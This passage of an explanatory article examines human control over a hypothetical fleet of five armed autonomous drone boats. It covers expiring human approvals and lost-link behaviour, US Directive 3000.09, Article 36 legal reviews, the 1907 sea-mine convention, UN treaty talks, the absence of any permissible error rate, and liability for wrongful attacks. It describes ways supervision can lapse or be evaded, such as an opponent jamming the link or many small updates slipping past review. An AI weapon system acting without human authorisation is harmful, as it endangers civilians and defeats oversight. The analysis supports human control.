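A navy could compromise by letting a person authorise attacks for a short time, for example on contacts faster than 25 knots in one sector for the next ten minutes. The boats could then attack even if they briefly lost communication with that person. This speed rule should spare the kayak but not a family in a speedboat, so it suits a combat zone with little civilian traffic far better than the busy coast.

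Militaries will be tempted to broaden any permission for the boats to fire without human supervision. Mark Gubrud of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control told Vice in 2014 that if militaries field systems capable of full autonomy, there will be "strong pressure" to use that autonomy in combat. A fleet that may fire whenever its link is down would also let an opponent choose when human supervision ends, for example by jamming the link while fishing boats surround the fleet.

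An armed drone boat is safer if it holds fire by default. If it holds fire only after it receives an order or detects a lost link, a missed order or a faulty detector leaves it free to attack. Designers can instead require a person to approve each attack on a particular contact, with the approval expiring after a few seconds unless a person renews it. If the radio breaks, a jammer blocks the link or the supervisor is distracted, the approval expires and the boat doesn't fire.

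## What do law and military policy require before deployment?

The main rules that apply before deployment are a US directive, a general duty to check that new weapons are lawful, and some older law on particular weapons, such as sea mines. As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A navy could build its boats so that every approval to attack expires within seconds, but neither international law nor US policy requires it.

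### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the most detailed of these texts. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander could satisfy it by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, then letting software pick the individual boats.

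Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon:

- works as expected in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts
- finishes an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or gets more input from an operator
- is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the harm they do

Testers also have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", so it wouldn't be enough to test the five boats one at a time.

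The directive's definition of failure includes those caused by human error, jamming and decoys, so a navy couldn't excuse an attack on the kayak by saying that an opponent had jammed the radio. But the directive only requires officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". They don't have to reach the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

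An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. If the software attacks the kayak by itself, that clearly counts. But if the software labels the kayak "attack craft" and an operator approves the attack, the operator did intend to hit that contact. On a narrow reading of the definition, that attack wouldn't count, and neither would the shooting of the fisherman off Dubai.

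### Which fleets need senior approval?

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before troops use them, but the five boats might not. The Department of Defense's directive exempts operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop before they do unacceptable damage, if they attack "materiel" (broadly, equipment) to defend a crewed vessel against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption includes "networked" defence, so the weapon apparently doesn't have to be aboard the vessel it protects.

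| How the navy sets up the five boats | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|
| A person selects every target, and the boats have no other mode | No |
| A person normally selects targets, but the boats also have a mode in which software does | Yes, unless another exemption covers that mode |
| Software selects small boats that threaten the crewed ship, and an operator can stop each attack | Probably not |
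| The same, but the boats are meant to keep attacking after they lose the link | Probably yes, since nobody could then stop them |
| The boats hunt for enemy warships far offshore and select them by type | Yes |

A navy therefore can't avoid the review just by making human approval the default setting.

The exemption for defending crewed ships makes sense for a gun that shoots down missiles, because a missile arrives in seconds and no fishing boat moves fast enough to be mistaken for one. It is poorly suited to the busy coast, where lawyers could dispute whether a boat with people in it is "materiel" and whether something as slow as a kayak can be part of a "time-critical" attack. If the exemption does apply, the fleet that puts kayakers in the most danger gets less scrutiny from senior officials than one that hunts warships in empty water.

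Weapons exempt from senior review still have to go through testing and legal review, and officials must document why each one qualifies. For weapons that aren't exempt, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need".

### An update due in September 2026

The 2023 text may already be out of date. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*). The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was September 3, but no updated version seems to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new text without publishing it.

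Critics disagree about how much needs to change. While the update was pending, Just Security argued for tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS favours treating a whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would suit the five boats, since one may label a vessel and another attack it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

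The Pentagon can also change or waive its own directive, which it couldn't do with a law. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would write requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. A Senate panel also approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Neither seems to have become law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate in November, which puts Reed in line to chair its Armed Services Committee from January 2027, so the bill's ideas may well return.

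Pentagon teams don't always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's "responsible AI" principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors an armed fleet, its classifier could become worse at recognising kayaks without anyone noticing.

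### Legal review of a fleet that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's directive also requires legal reviews, including reviews of modified weapons. States don't have to publish their reviews.

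A new rifle bullet is comparatively easy to review, because it injures people in much the same way wherever soldiers use it. The lawfulness of using the five boats depends on their surroundings, because a "hostile" report is far more likely to be wrong off the busy coast than in a combat zone. A reviewer would need to know at least:

- the exact software version, and which settings a commander can change at sea
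- the measured error rates for each kind of vessel, including kayaks, and the conditions in which testers measured them
- the traffic and weather where the navy plans to use the fleet
- how many boats must agree before an attack, and what happens when the fleet gains or loses a boat
- what the boats do when they lose a link or receive false signals
- whether the software keeps learning after the review

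The reviewer could approve the fleet for a combat zone far offshore and reject it for the busy coast. These conditions protect the paddler only if the navy turns them into orders or software limits.

Article 36 doesn't explicitly address updates. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews recommends a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function. A lawyer could argue that retraining the classifier on photographs of trawlers doesn't alter the weapon's function, even if the update causes more kayaks to be classified as hostile.

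The Department of Defense's directive requires a new senior review if the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Moving the fleet from an empty range to a fishing ground could require a new review. Small monthly updates might never trigger one, even if twelve of them together changed the classifier a great deal. To prevent this, reviewers could compare each new version with the last one they approved, not with last month's.

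Lawyers may also have little time for their review. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lawyers to complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. He also barred the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. His order covers weapons used against drone aircraft and does not apply to armed boats. Under a similar deadline for the five boats, a lawyer would have time to read the test report but probably not to wait for new trials with kayaks at dusk.

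### The 1907 convention on sea mines

States have already faced a sea weapon that attacks without a person's decision and can't tell ships apart. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, whatever flag the ship flies. The 1907 Hague convention on automatic submarine contact mines didn't ban the weapon, but set conditions:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
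- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.
- Nobody may lay contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports with the sole aim of intercepting commercial shipping.
- A navy that uses anchored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. If it stops watching them, it must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

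The idea behind the one-hour limit for unanchored mines would suit drone boats, which could disarm themselves a set time after losing their link. But an hour would be far too long, because a mine drifting at 2 knots covers two nautical miles in an hour, while a boat at 35 knots covers 35. To keep the boat within two miles, the limit would have to be under four minutes.

The law tolerates mines, which can't distinguish a freighter from a cruiser at all. That is a reasonable argument for tolerating imperfect drone boats, but the comparison fails in two ways. An anchored mine stays where the navy laid it, so a captain who knows about the minefield can sail around it. The Corsair has a range of more than 1,000 nautical miles, and a warning that covered so large an area would be useless to a fisherman. A mine's effects are also easy to foresee, because it threatens any ship that touches it. The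 five boats would let most vessels pass and then chase one for reasons its crew couldn't guess.

The convention doesn't legally cover drone boats either. Its wording applies to contact mines and doesn't mention mines that respond to a ship's sound or magnetism. It binds its parties only when every state in the war has joined it. The duty to warn shipping applies beyond the convention. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken customary international law by failing to disclose the mines it had laid in Nicaraguan waters.

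### Should the law ban unpredictable weapons?

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that it repeated this call in November 2026. The restrictions it suggested in 2021 included limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and using the weapons only where no civilians are present. Off the busy coast, the five boats would fail the first test by attacking a fishing boat with a bomb under its nets, which is a military objective because of its use, not its nature. They would fail the second because civilians sail past all day.

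About 100 states support adopting binding rules relatively soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States has long held that existing law is sufficient. That law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether a sailor or software selects the target.

A state that is willing to ignore the existing ban on attacking civilians would probably ignore a new treaty banning full autonomy too. Such a ban would also be hard to verify, since a change of settings can turn a boat that waits for human approval to attack into one that doesn't.

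Much of existing law applies to the attack itself, whereas a ban on unpredictable weapons would stop a navy from deploying the fleet. Legal review comes before deployment, but each state reviews its own weapons, usually in private. A treaty could set a common standard for those reviews even if outsiders couldn't check every boat's settings.

A treaty would first need workable definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states haven't agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. "Unpredictable" is harder to define because a fleet's predictability depends on its surroundings, so the same five boats might be legal in empty water but illegal near a fishing harbour.

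The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reached a compromise on November 21, 2026, at the end of a five-day review conference in Geneva. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Russian objections over procedure had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

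The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because states have agreed to draft an instrument after more than ten years of talks, but it could end up as voluntary guidelines.

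The states that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, A News reports. But such a treaty would bind only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia never joined the one on landmines.

### No permissible error rate

None of these texts specifies how many harmless vessels the five-boat fleet may attack by mistake, or how many encounters it must complete without such an attack before deployment.

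| Text | Permissible error rate | Amount of testing | Retesting after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No number, only "acceptable levels" | No number, only "rigorous" and "realistic" | Yes, "appropriate" testing |
| Article 36 | None | None | No explicit duty |
| 1907 mine convention | None | None | None |
| Planned UN instrument | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted |

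The Department of Defense's directive assigns a senior official to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but contains no such threshold. It also requires designers to follow the safety standard MIL-STD-882E. An appendix to that standard gives example probability levels, such as "improbable" for a mishap with less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening over an item's life. The standard uses these levels to rank risks and help decide who has to accept them, but it doesn't prohibit a weapon whose chance of a mishap exceeds a particular level.

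A sea trial couldn't show that a boat has only a one-in-a-million chance of making any wrongful attack in a year. If the boat meets 200 harmless vessels a day, that chance means about one wrongful attack in 73 billion encounters.

The directive is much clearer about retesting. After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must be tested to make sure critical safety features haven't got worse. Some changes may require new operational tests of the whole system. But the 2025 cuts left the Pentagon's independent test office, which directs this work, with far fewer staff. The directive also doesn't list the critical safety features. The classifier's error rate on kayaks ought to be one of them, but a program manager could decide that only the weapon's safety lock counts.

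A general rule can reasonably leave out numbers, because an error rate that is acceptable for shooting down missiles over empty sea would be far too high for a harbour patrol. Testers under pressure can also meet a fixed target by staging easy encounters. But without a number, two officials can disagree about whether 300 error-free encounters provide "sufficient" confidence, and both will have complied with the directive. The navy could avoid this by setting a number for each mission before the trials begin.

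### Who answers for a wrongful attack?

If the fleet sinks a neutral freighter, the state that sent the boats is the most likely to pay compensation. International law holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, and the state can't avoid that responsibility by blaming software its forces chose to deploy. It could still argue that its forces took every feasible precaution and made an honest mistake, and lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake breaks the law.

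States sometimes pay compensation without settling that question. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, but didn't admit legal liability. The freighter's flag state would also have to prove whose boats attacked the ship, which is difficult when nobody claims the attack.

A commander faces criminal punishment only in narrower circumstances. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, although some courts have also accepted recklessness. A commander who reasonably believed the label "attack craft" would probably not be guilty, but one who knew that nine in ten "hostile" reports were wrong and still let the boats attack on the label alone might be. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but that rule is hard to apply to drone boats because software can't commit a crime. A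 navy can discipline an officer for carelessness that isn't criminal. The White House memorandum says commanders remain accountable, but in a passage about free speech, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, not about attacks on foreign vessels.

A state can owe compensation for a mistaken attack even when there is nobody to punish. Suppose a drone boat kills a paddler. The developers used the best data they had, the testers followed their plan, the lawyer approved the software version, and the operator had 20 seconds to examine an eight-pixel image. Each of them may have acted reasonably.

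The manufacturer is the least likely to be held liable, at least in American courts. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued companies that helped build the Vincennes' Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected their claims because the deaths arose from combat. Outside combat, American contractors have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that hid the fact that its classifier had trouble with kayaks could lose that defence, though the combat rule might still protect it.

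The maker may also be unable to fix a dangerous fleet alone. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. A navy has good reason to want this, because a supplier could otherwise switch off its boats during a battle. But if the maker discovers that the latest version mistakes kayaks for attack craft, it can only warn the navy, which decides whether the boats stay in harbour.
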